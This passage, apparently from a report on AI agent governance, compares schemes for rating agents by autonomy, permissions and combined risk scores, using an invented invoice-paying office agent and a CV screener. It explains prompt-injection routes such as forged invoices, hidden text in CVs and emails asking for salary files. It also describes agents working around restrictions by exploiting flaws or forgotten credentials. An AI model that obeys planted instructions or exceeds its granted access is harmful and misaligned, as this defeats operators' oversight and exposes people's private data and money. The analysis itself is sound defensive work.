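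Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what its owners allow. They developed the scales at the oil company ExxonMobil, as part of a programme based on the NIST framework. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out repairs at capability level 4, but the company allows it only level 3, with a person supervising, because a badly run repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3 but may only give advice, at level 2, because installing the wrong equipment in a well is irreversible.

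In this scheme, an agent's capability limits the autonomy it is allowed. The limit seems too strict for simple systems. A system that only recognises patterns may not go above level 1, where it acts only when a person calls on it. A spam filter does little more than recognise patterns, yet it works all day without anyone calling on it, and few people would want to approve each decision. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which fits the spam filter better.

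With so many scales in use, a level means little without the name of its scale. The office agent's overnight payments could plausibly get the following ratings.

| Scale | Range | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | 7 | It does the job and reports in the morning |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 1–5 | 5 | The manager can only read the logs or switch it off |
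| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 0–5 | 4 | It works alone within set conditions, and people handle the rest |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1–5 | 4 | People set the goals and limits in advance but don't approve each action |
| Mirsky, as used in *Agents of Chaos* | 0–5 | 2 | It works alone but can't reliably tell when to hand over |

The last rating assumes that the office agent resembles the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which sent email, ran commands and managed files but did not reliably recognise the limits of their competence. A rule against using any agent above level 3 for payroll would allow this agent if the rule used Mirsky's scale, but forbid it if the rule used any of the others.

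Engin and Hand worry that a system can change while its label stays the same. They propose tracking three dimensions over time: who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs and who is accountable for the results. They also identify thresholds at which oversight should change, such as the point where people can no longer check every output. The screener would cross that threshold if applications rose from 200 to 2,000 a month and the recruiter could still read only 200. A level assigned when the employer bought the screener would not reflect this change, but the employer could notice it by tracking the share of applications the recruiter opens.

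If a system's category changed every month, its owners would struggle to plan, and Engin and Hand accept that categories can react too much to minor fluctuations. An employer might therefore reassess the screener only after the share of applications opened had stayed below a set figure for several months.

Levels and dimensions are compatible, since each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions is an ordinal scale. The disagreement is over whether a single level can describe everything that matters about a system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise for AI that does scientific research. It rates autonomy on a single six-level scale and separately reports other properties, including capability, generality, reliability and risk.

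An entry for the office agent could follow the same pattern: "Pays invoices of up to €5,000 at L5, adds suppliers at L4, can read and change 120,000 files." This is nearly as short as a single label, and an insurer or auditor can see from it which actions nobody approves. The levels come from the agent's approval settings, but counting the files requires inspecting what the agent can reach.

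## Classifying a system by the data and tools it can reach

Many security engineers would classify an agent by the damage it could do rather than by its intended purpose, because its permissions limit that damage. An agent whose login doesn't give it access to the payroll system can't change salaries there, whether its job is to pay invoices or book travel, and even if it misinterprets an instruction or someone tricks it.

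This approach avoids a weakness of the intended-purpose test. The finance manager can give the office agent a new purpose with one sentence without changing which folders it can open. Permissions also require less judgement to assess, because an assessor can read them from the settings. Two assessors who look up the office agent's payment limit will both find €5,000, even if they disagree about whether a manager who is asleep can intervene.

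The ceiling holds only if something outside the agent enforces it. A bank that rejects every payment above €5,000 will do so however the agent behaves. A limit written in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the agent could overlook it or make an exception after reading a forged invoice. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both clear instructions and restricted access in their October guidance, but an assessor should count only the restrictions as permissions.

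Permissions also only limit what a system itself does. A scheme based on them would probably put the screener in the lowest class, despite its influence on who gets a job. When people use a system's output to make decisions about other people, permissions can't replace the intended-purpose test.

### Credentials, scopes and rights

A credential is what a program presents to get into another system, such as a password or a long string of characters called a key or token. A scope limits what a credential allows. For example, a token for the manager's mailbox might let the agent read messages but not send them.

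Permissions within a system are usually rights to read data, write data (which includes changing and deleting it) or execute programs. The right to execute is the hardest to limit because a program can often read and write anything that the account running it can. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues rated could run any code.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The office agent needs to read invoices, pay existing suppliers and answer their emails, but not to delete the marketing department's files.

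Companies often give agents more access than this because it is quicker. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes several common shortcuts. Some people give an agent their password, or run it on their computer under their own account. The agent can then do whatever they can, and others may be unable to tell who did what. This makes used access hard to measure. If the finance manager and the office agent share a login, an assessor can't tell from the access logs which of them opened a file.

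Other companies give the agent a permanent key to an online service. According to NIST, such keys give broad access to the service and work for anyone who obtains a copy. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend that each agent have its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials with narrow scopes. Newer standards allow finer control. For example, the office agent could receive permission to pay one supplier €1,430 today instead of general permission to make payments.

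That would be safer, but the assessor would have no fixed list of permissions to count and would have to examine the policy for approving requests instead.

### Four measures of access

An assessor can compute at least four measures from an inventory of data, tools and permissions:

- the number of records the system can reach in each sensitivity class
- the number of other systems it can reach
- the share of its tools that can write data, spend money or run code
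- the share of its permissions that it doesn't use

All the inputs below are invented. They describe the office agent before the company moved the salary and health files out of its reach.

| Sensitivity class | Shared files | Emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Internal | 91,000 | 27,000 | 118,000 |
| Confidential business records | 8,100 | 2,700 | 10,800 |
| Sensitive records about individuals | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
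| All records | 120,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

Moving the 900 sensitive files reduces the number of sensitive records about individuals by 75%, but a single total would show a reduction of only 0.6%. The remaining 300 sensitive records are all in the mailbox.

The agent connects directly to four systems: the shared drive, the mailbox, the accounting software and the bank. Three other online services let users reset a password by email, so the agent could probably use the mailbox to get into those too, for a total of seven systems. An assessor who read only the list of connections would miss those three.

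The agent has twelve tools. Five only read: they search files, open files, read email, look up suppliers and check payments. Another five write: they edit files, delete files, send email, add suppliers and change suppliers' details. One pays invoices, and one runs scripts in spreadsheets. Seven of the twelve (58%) can write, spend money or run code.

Finally, the company has granted the agent 40 separate permissions, and its logs show that it used 14 of them in the last 90 days. The unused share is:

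(permissions granted − permissions used) ÷ permissions granted = (40 − 14) ÷ 40 = 65%

The same measures produce very different results for the screener if its database keeps a year of applications and the assessor counts all of them as sensitive.

| Measure | Office agent | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive records about individuals | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| Systems reachable | 7 | 1 |
| Tools that write, spend or run code | 7 of 12 | 0 of 1 |
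| Unused permissions | 26 of 40 | 0 of 1 |

The office agent has more access by three of the measures, but the screener can read 20 times as many sensitive records. The EU AI Act's criteria for extending its high-risk list include the nature and amount of data, so they would cover this difference but not the difference in tools. A company that wanted one ranking would have to decide how many sensitive records are as worrying as one payment tool.

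Each measure can also mislead on its own. If the company gave the office agent twelve more tools that only look up train times, the share of its tools that write, spend or run code would fall from 58% to 29%, but the agent would be just as powerful. The assessor should therefore report both the number and the share of tools that write, spend or run code.

The unused share depends on the period and on how finely the company divides permissions. Over a whole year, the agent might use 18 of its 40 permissions, because some tasks arise only when the accounts close, and the unused share would be 55%. If the company replaced all 40 permissions with a single one called "full access", the agent would use it every day and the unused share would fall to zero, so the least careful arrangement would get the best score.

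Counting records avoids that problem. If the agent opened 4,000 different files in a year, it left about 97% of the 120,000 files unopened, however the company labels its permissions. If the unopened share is high, the company could probably remove a lot of access with little effect on the agent's work. The share doesn't measure how dangerous the access is, since the agent might use its power to pay invoices every night and never open 50,000 old newsletters.

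### Why combinations matter more than counts

The programmer Simon Willison explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, and can send information out. An agent that can read twenty private databases may be safer than one that can read a single mailbox, because a mailbox contains both private data and messages from outsiders.

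Prompt injection is a danger because language models don't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the text they should only read. A stranger could send the finance manager an email with hidden instructions to send back the salary file. The office agent might then use its existing access to find the file and send it, so the stranger wouldn't need a password.

Removing any one of the three properties blocks this kind of data theft. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. Without outside content, an outsider can't give the agent instructions, and without a way to send data out, the data stays inside the company. A score that adds up permissions doesn't reflect this, because it rises only slightly when the third property is added to the other two, even though that addition makes the theft possible.

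Two of the office agent's twelve tools are enough to give it all three properties. The tool that reads email exposes it to private data and messages from strangers, and the tool that sends email lets it pass that data to outsiders. The screener has only two of the properties. It reads private data and CVs that applicants wrote themselves, but it can't send anything to anyone. An applicant could still hide text in a CV that tells the screener to rank it first. Willison's rule doesn't cover this attack because it concerns data theft.

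Meta (2025) proposed a broader version in *Agents Rule of Two*. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes inputs that may be untrustworthy.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three properties, Meta wants its actions to be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. The third property covers any change the agent makes, so the rule applies to more than data theft. Suppose a forged invoice persuades the office agent to replace a supplier's bank details. No data leaves the company, but the agent has read untrustworthy text, reached a sensitive system and changed a record. Under Meta's rule, it shouldn't be able to do this overnight without such a check.

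An agent with only two of the properties satisfies Meta's rule but can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and manages a public website might follow a hidden instruction to delete the site. Meta's diagram originally labelled this combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to make changes as safe. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" after Willison objected that the pair could do harm even without access to private data.

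Both rules are easy to apply to a large number of tools. The assessor marks each tool for the three properties and checks whether the whole toolset covers them. With twelve tools, this avoids having to examine all 220 possible sets of three.

Assessors can read some of a system's access from its settings, but some of the marks require judgement. For example, an assessor has to decide whether an email from a long-standing supplier is trustworthy, because a criminal may have taken over the supplier's account. Outward channels are also easy to overlook. A calendar invitation to an outside guest carries text out of the company, and so does the reference on a bank payment.

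The marks need regular updates too, because a company can create a dangerous combination one tool at a time. Many developers now connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a thriving market in MCP tools and gives the example of Zapier, which has a catalogue of 30,000. An employee who adds a harmless-looking tool for posting updates to a website may give an agent the outward channel it lacked.

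Agents that work together need to be checked together. If the screener passed whole CVs to the office agent so the office agent could invite the best applicants, a stranger's text would reach an agent that can read private files and send email. Passing only names and email addresses would leave much less room for hidden instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels.

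### NIST's work on tools, identity and controls

Companies could compare these measures more easily if they used the same categories. Without them, one company might classify a tool that drafts emails but doesn't send them as a writing tool, while another might classify it as harmless. NIST held a workshop of about 140 experts on how to classify agents' tools, and noted afterwards that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy. Participants suggested several ways to organise one, including by what each tool does.

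A second gap is agent identity. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks how an organisation might identify its agents and what information an agent's identity should include. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST used public comments on the paper for its August post on shortcuts, then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

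*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper, argues that existing frameworks can handle simple agents, but that highly autonomous agents raise unsolved questions about delegated authority and access control at scale. One such question is how much of the finance manager's authority should pass to a second agent when the office agent asks it for help. Fisher and Galluzzo mention a specification under development that is meant to narrow permissions each time one agent delegates to another.

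NIST is preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, with one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. When NIST updated the page in October 2026, the only overlay text was a January outline for predictive AI. That outline may suit the screener, but the finance manager's company can't yet look up the controls for its office agent.

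NIST has also drafted a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a separate index for attacks on agents. NIST (2026) released the draft on November 9 and is taking comments until December 18. A common list of attacks could help assessors report which ones they considered when judging a combination of tools.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a consultation with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities. They wanted detailed permissions that an organisation's policies can govern. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents and could benefit. RAND, a research organisation, had independent reviewers check for such bias. The ranking reflects what a small group of experts thinks is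 important, so it is not evidence that permission frameworks prevent harm.

### What the settings leave out

The main objection to classifying systems by permissions is that the damage a system can do depends on everything it can reach, which may be more than the settings show. An assessor who recorded only the invoice folder that the office agent's owners had in mind would have missed more than 100,000 other files the agent could reach.

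Careful settings don't fully solve this. A conventional payment program stops with an error when it reaches a locked folder, but an agent may look for a way around the restriction to complete its task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a security flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

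An agent that works around a restriction can cause what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, in which it takes significant actions that nobody asked for and that break its operator's limits or security measures. Their examples include making unauthorised payments, contacting outside parties without authorisation, and exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

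These examples show what could happen, not how often it would happen with an agent in a finance department. They still give reason to doubt that a list of permissions reliably limits what an agent can do. They also show that an agent can exceed its limits with no attacker involved, whereas the combination rules mainly address outsiders who plant instructions. The agencies' definition of a control incident separates these two cases by excluding actions that result from prompt injection.

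Web access is especially hard to measure from a system's settings. Many sites let anyone fill in a form, so an agent with a browser can send a complaint, place a booking or post a comment without a credential. A single setting that allows the browser therefore gives the agent some power to act on a huge number of other organisations' systems. Counting the browser as one tool and the web as one system would greatly understate the agent's reach.

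### Testing what an agent can reach

Defenders of the permissions approach can reply that an assessor can also measure reachable access by testing it. The simplest test is to log in with the agent's credentials and try to open things the agent shouldn't be able to open.

Suppose the company restricts the office agent to the invoice folder, which holds 4,000 files, and wants to check that the other 116,000 are now closed to it. A tester picks 300 of them at random and can't open any. But if 1% of the files were still open, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with as many as about 1,160 open files. A script could try all 116,000 instead, and the company should at least check every file with salary or health details.

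Testing each file separately finds ordinary mistakes in the settings but misses routes with several steps, such as a password in an old spreadsheet that opens the accounting system. To find those, the company needs people or AI systems to try to get past its controls, which is called red-teaming. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend red-teaming with both people and AI before deployment, but say developers should use AI for it only where actions beyond the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. The finance manager's company could run the test on a copy of its network with dummy files and a disconnected payment service.

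A test can prove that a route exists but not that none does, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might find one. Reachable access also depends on the model's capability. If the company replaced the office agent's model with a better one, the new model might find the password that the old one missed, even if no settings had changed. A test report should therefore include the model and the date, and the company should repeat the test after an upgrade.

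The company can also reduce the gap between granted and reachable access, which makes the settings a better guide to what the agent can reach. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. If the office agent could connect only to the shared drive, the mailbox, the accounting software and the bank, it could still read a password-reset email, but it couldn't open the website where the new password works. It could then reach four systems instead of seven, provided that the gateway has no flaws and none of the four systems gives it a route to others.

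## Scores that combine autonomy, access and consequences

A company with 300 AI agents can't review them all at once, so it has to decide which to review first. Separate ratings for autonomy, access and possible harm don't give a clear order when one agent rates higher on autonomy and another on access. Many schemes therefore combine the ratings into a single score or tier. If a full review takes three working days, reviewing all 300 agents would take 900 days, but reviewing 20 agents in the top tier would take 60.

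Managers who want to deploy an agent can also use its tier to look up the controls it needs, without negotiating each one. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a low-risk agent needs documentation and audit logs, and a medium-risk agent also needs controls such as a kill switch. A high-risk agent may need outside validation and board approval.

### How US bank examiners assess risk

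The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework the regulator issued to its bank examiners in November. It suggests that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency", roughly how much of the deciding and acting passes from people to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

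*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists factors a bank might consider. These include autonomy, permission scope, data sensitivity, reversibility, provenance (where a system comes from) and how much other systems depend on it.

The framework also helps with the dispute over whether a sleeping person can oversee an agent, which other schemes leave open. It describes "human-on-the-loop" control as active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The finance manager has the authority to stop the office agent at two in the morning but is not monitoring it, so the agent's overnight run would not qualify.

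The framework contains an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers, but Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no enforceable standards. Two banks could weigh the same factors differently without breaking any rule.

### TrustX ARC and the highest rating

ARC is more prescriptive. An assessor rates an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, averages the ratings and notes the highest. The assessor also picks one of the five user roles, from L1 (operator) to L5 (observer). The tier then follows from these rules:

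- The agent is low-risk if every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- It is medium-risk if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. L3 or L4 can also lift a borderline agent from low to medium.
- It is high-risk if any rating is 3 or if it works at L5.

The last rule stops harmless features from hiding a dangerous one. Suppose an agent can carry out any transaction and its actions are irreversible, but it gets the lowest rating on everything else. Its average is:

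(10 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 12 = 1.33

If the tier depended only on the average, with a cut-off of 1.5, this agent would be low-risk. Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who designed ARC, argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one.

However, under their rules the average never changes an agent's risk level. They write that it helps to separate medium risk from low, but any rating of 2 or 3 already makes an agent medium- or high-risk, and an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one such rating.

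The rules also give most agents a high rating. Of the seven types of agent that ARC's designers scored as examples, four were high-risk, three were medium-risk and none were low-risk. One of the medium-risk examples is an autocomplete tool for programmers, whose suggestions have no effect until someone accepts them. It gets a 2 for remembering the session and another 2 for seeing confidential code, although elsewhere in the same paper the designers expect such a tool to be low-risk. If 200 of a company's 300 agents were high-risk, the company would still have to decide which of those to examine first, and it could use the average to rank them.

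Because the highest rating decides the tier, one wrong rating can change it. In ARC's example, a transaction agent, which makes payments and purchases, gets a 1 for action authority. Under the rubric, though, a 1 is only for agents that read or advise, and full authority to execute transactions gets a 3. Changing the 1 to a 3 would raise the agent's average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but would move it from medium to high risk.

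The table shows how an assessor might rate the two invented systems.

| Dimension | Office agent | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Decision scope | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling (whether actions feed into later ones) | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | 3 | 1 |
| System reach | 3 | 1 |
| Blast radius (how widely harm could spread) | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence (how much it remembers) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 2 |
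| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths (ways for data to get out) | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | 2.42 | 1.58 |
| **Tier** | High | High |

The office agent would be high-risk even if the assessor had misjudged several of these ratings, but the screener is high-risk because of only two ratings. An assessor who rated job applications as "confidential" instead of "regulated", and the screener as affecting one department instead of the public, would give it two 2s and a medium tier.

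### Multiplying impact by autonomy

*Recursive Governance* has a formula for the agents a bank uses:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's impact, from 1 to 10, and A is its autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is a score for its tools. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5 to T, and each tool that reads an outside source adds 1. A tool that can write adds 2.5 if its changes are reversible and 5 if they aren't. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38.

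Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the highest-risk tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest. The paper calls the highest-risk tier "Tier 1", but in ARC "Tier 1" is the lowest-risk tier, so a company that used both schemes would need to be careful with the labels.

The cap on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 agents in the paper's simulation is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the formula added the tool weights to impact times autonomy, the indexer would score 32. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and is in the lowest-risk tier.

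Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools alone cannot lift an agent out of the lowest-risk tier, because they add at most 8 points. But tools can move an agent that is already fairly close to the cut-off into the next tier. Five of the six agents in the simulation's middle tier would be in the lowest-risk tier without their tool scores. One of them, which values collateral, scores 15.8. If its developer merged two of its reversible writing tools into one, it would score 14.8 and fall into the lowest-risk tier, although it could still do the same things.

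For the office agent, suppose an assessor sets the impact at 7. The paper's description of autonomy level 3 is that a person reviews a log of actions each day, which fits the manager's morning summary. The agent's twelve tools add up to at least 22.5 on any plausible reading of the categories, so T is 20:

R = 0.6 × (7 × 3) + 0.4 × 20 = 20.6

This puts the agent in the middle tier, but the same agent could be in either of the other two if the manager oversaw it differently. If the manager approved every action, its autonomy would be 1 and its score 12.2, in the lowest-risk tier. If nobody reviewed individual actions or read the summary, its autonomy would be 5 and its score 29, in the highest-risk tier.

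The screener's impact is 5, the paper's benchmark for systems that advise a human decision-maker. If its autonomy is 1 and it has one tool that reads internal data, its score is:

R = 0.6 × (5 × 1) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2

An agent in the simulation that only reads audit logs gets the same score.

ARC gives a group of connected agents the tier of its riskiest member. *Recursive Governance* leaves each agent's tier unchanged but blocks every agent that depends, directly or indirectly, on one that has failed its tests. In the simulation, the failure of one trading agent blocked six others. If the office agent emailed invitations to the screener's top 200 applicants, a failed test of the screener would also block the office agent. The company's invoices would then go unpaid until someone fixed the problem or separated the invoice work from the invitations.

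### Scoring flaws in agents

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, scores individual security flaws in agents rather than whole agents. Its scheme, AIVSS, builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP argues that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember acts as a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. An assessor therefore rates the agent on ten factors, including autonomy, tools and unpredictability, scoring each one 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present.

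*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, applied version 0.5 of the scheme. That version averages the flaw's severity and the sum of the ten factors, both of which run from 0 to 10, so that the result does too. It then scales the result down if attacks are still immature or if defences are in place.

Averaging a flaw's severity with the agent's factors is a poor way to represent amplification, because it can lower the score. Suppose the office agent has a flaw with a severity of 8, and its ten factors add up to 5.5. The combined score is 6.75, so the flaw looks less serious in the agent than it did on its own. The factors would have to add up to more than 8 to raise the score. In March, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced a newer version that describes the flaw's severity as a baseline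 and the agent's capabilities as an uplift, which fits the idea of amplification better.

The factors also partly measure sophistication, which the OCC considers less important than consequences. A rules-based agent that makes payments might score 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for tools, a total of 1.5. An advanced drafting model could score 1 for unpredictability, 1 for opacity and 0.5 for its awareness of context, a total of 2.5. The drafting model therefore scores higher on these factors than the payment agent, the reverse of the OCC's example. The severity rating may correct for this, since a flaw in a payment agent can probably do more damage.

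Established schemes can give the same flaw different severity ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored threats to systems built on language models with both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's older risk rating method. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity, and it rated six threats "critical", while CVSS rated none that high. OWASP's method includes factors that CVSS leaves out, such as what an attacker stands to gain, and it grades damage from 0 to 9, whereas CVSS has only three levels.

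### The problem with adding or multiplying ranks

*Recursive Governance* multiplies impact by autonomy, so an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 gets the same product as one with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5. Nothing shows that the two are equally risky. The first could ruin a company if the person approving its actions missed one bad trade, while the second might make small mistakes all day that do little harm in total.

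This affects which tests the agents get. With an autonomy of 1, an agent can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so it stays in the lowest-risk tier whatever its impact. Agents in the highest-risk tier must pass prompt injection tests, but those in the lowest-risk tier need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. An agent that proposes very large trades could therefore skip the injection tests because someone approves each trade, even though hidden instructions might lead it to propose a trade that looks reasonable to the approver.

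Multiplying impact by autonomy is a problem because both scales are ordinal. Any other increasing numbers would describe the levels equally well, but changing the numbers can change the order of the products. For example, an agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 2 scores 16, and one with an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 5 scores 20, so the second looks riskier. If the designers had numbered the autonomy levels from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would be 32 and 28, and the first would look riskier.

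Adding ranks has the same problem. In ARC, an agent with three 2s and nine 1s totals 15, and an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s totals 14. If the high rating were worth 5 points instead of 3, the second agent would total 16 and rank higher. Adding also counts overlapping dimensions more than once. For example, a tool for emailing outsiders may raise an agent's ratings for both system reach and data egress paths.

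Multiplying quantities makes sense when they have real units, such as the office agent's error rate and the value of its payments. Doubling the error rate doubles the expected value of wrong payments.

ARC uses the highest rating, which avoids much of the problem because the highest rating stays the highest however the designers number the levels. This still assumes that a 3 for data sensitivity should be treated the same as a 3 for autonomy, but that is easier to defend than a claim about the exact distances between levels. However, the rule can't detect dangerous combinations. An agent that reads confidential files, takes in text from strangers and can send messages through controlled channels might get nothing above a 2, although those three properties together make data theft possible.

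A lookup table can score combinations of an agent's ranks without arithmetic on them. According to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), CVSS 4.0 turns an assessor's ratings into a six-digit code and looks up the score for that code in a table of 270 entries. The ten levels of impact and five of autonomy in *Recursive Governance* make only 50 combinations, so a committee could assign a tier to each. For example, it could put impact 10 with autonomy 1 in the top tier and impact 2 with autonomy 5 in the lowest, and an auditor could question either choice directly.

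The table would still contain judgements, and it becomes impractical as dimensions are added. ARC's twelve dimensions, with three ratings each, produce 531,441 combinations. Designers would have to group them first, and the grouping could hide the same kinds of assumptions that a formula does.

### How the scores compare with the EU classes

| Method | Office agent | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk, if sold only for finance work | High-risk |
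| ARC | High | High |
| *Recursive Governance* | Middle tier (20.6) | Lowest-risk tier (3.2) |

*Recursive Governance* ranks the two systems in the opposite order to the EU AI Act. One reason is that it defines impact as the maximum "financial or operational harm". The head of the business line sets the number and the chief risk officer countersigns it, and both are likely to think first of harm to their own institution. Rejecting a good applicant may do an employer very little harm, but the Act is concerned with the harm to the applicant.

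Redefining impact to include applicants would not be enough to move the screener into the middle tier, for which the cut-off is 15.2. Even with an impact of 10, the screener would score only 6.2, because the recruiter's decision keeps its autonomy at 1. If the assessor instead defined the screener's task as the ranking alone and set its autonomy at 5, an impact of 5 would give it a score of exactly 15.2.

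ARC and the Act both rate the screener high-risk, but for different reasons. ARC's tier depends on the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected, and it has no dimension for what the output is used to decide. If the employer used the same software and personal records to pick contestants for a staff quiz, it would still be high-risk under ARC because of the data alone. ARC has a checklist that includes credit decisions, but it affects only the recommended controls, not the tier.

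An employer therefore can't infer a system's legal class from its score. The screener would be subject to the Act's high-risk duties once they apply, even if the company ranked it last for review.

### Scores for triage and profiles without a total

Defenders of combined scores can reply that the scores are meant for triage. A company deciding which systems to examine first needs only a rough order, and the extremes are usually clear. In the *Recursive Governance* simulation, an agent that executes trades scores 35.2 and one that feeds a status dashboard scores 1.6. Almost everyone would examine the trading agent first, whatever they thought of the formula.

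This is a good reply if a mistake only delays an agent's review from January to March. It is weaker when the tier also decides which tests an agent gets, because an agent wrongly placed in the bottom tier may never get the test that would reveal the mistake. To reduce this risk, a company could fully review a few randomly chosen low-tier agents each quarter and place any agent with an impact of 8 or more in at least the middle tier. Neither scheme has been checked against real incidents, which is another reason to review lower-ranked agents too.

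A label can also remain in use after its original purpose no longer applies. In the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated securities with the top credit rating, AAA, as similarly safe, whether they were ordinary corporate debt or complicated bundles of mortgage risk. A "medium risk" tier could likewise include agents that pose quite different dangers.

The alternative is to report the separate ratings without a total. One system then clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The office agent clearly outranks the screener on the ARC ratings above. But if the data dimension used the number of sensitive records instead of a three-point rating, the screener would be higher on that dimension, and neither system would clearly outrank the other.

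Profiles suit organizations where different people deal with different harms. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI can add to existing risks such as operational, compliance and credit risk. For the office agent, the people who manage operational risk would handle wrong payments, and those who manage compliance would handle leaked salary details. Each group could sort the company's agents by the ratings relevant to its work.

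The drawback is that three hundred agents with twelve ratings each produce 3,600 numbers, which few boards would read. A company could instead keep the tier and print only the ratings that caused it. The office agent's entry might be "High: pays invoices overnight, can email salary files to outsiders", and the screener's "High: personal data, ranks 2,000 applicants a month". A reviewer would then know to check the office agent's permissions and approval steps, and the quality of the screener's ranking.

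## Capability tests and records of what agents do

The ratings behind a combined score mostly come from settings, documents and an assessor's judgement. An assessor could instead look at what an agent does, by testing it or reading records of its use.

People who prefer tests can point out that permissions can change quickly. The finance manager could raise the office agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000 in a minute, and any classification that relied on the old limit would be wrong. Software companies also change settings for many customers at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier examines the agent's tool calls.

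A model's capability doesn't depend on such settings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, focused on capability when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It considers capability more important than alignment (how well a model's aims match people's) in limiting the risk that people catastrophically lose control of current models, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

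Anthropic argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so pre-release tests can't fully predict it. On this view, records of use are a better guide than those tests to how much autonomy people grant.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes four steps:

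1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task. For most tasks, it takes an average of the successful times as the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task six times, usually with automatic scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

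The curve has this form:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

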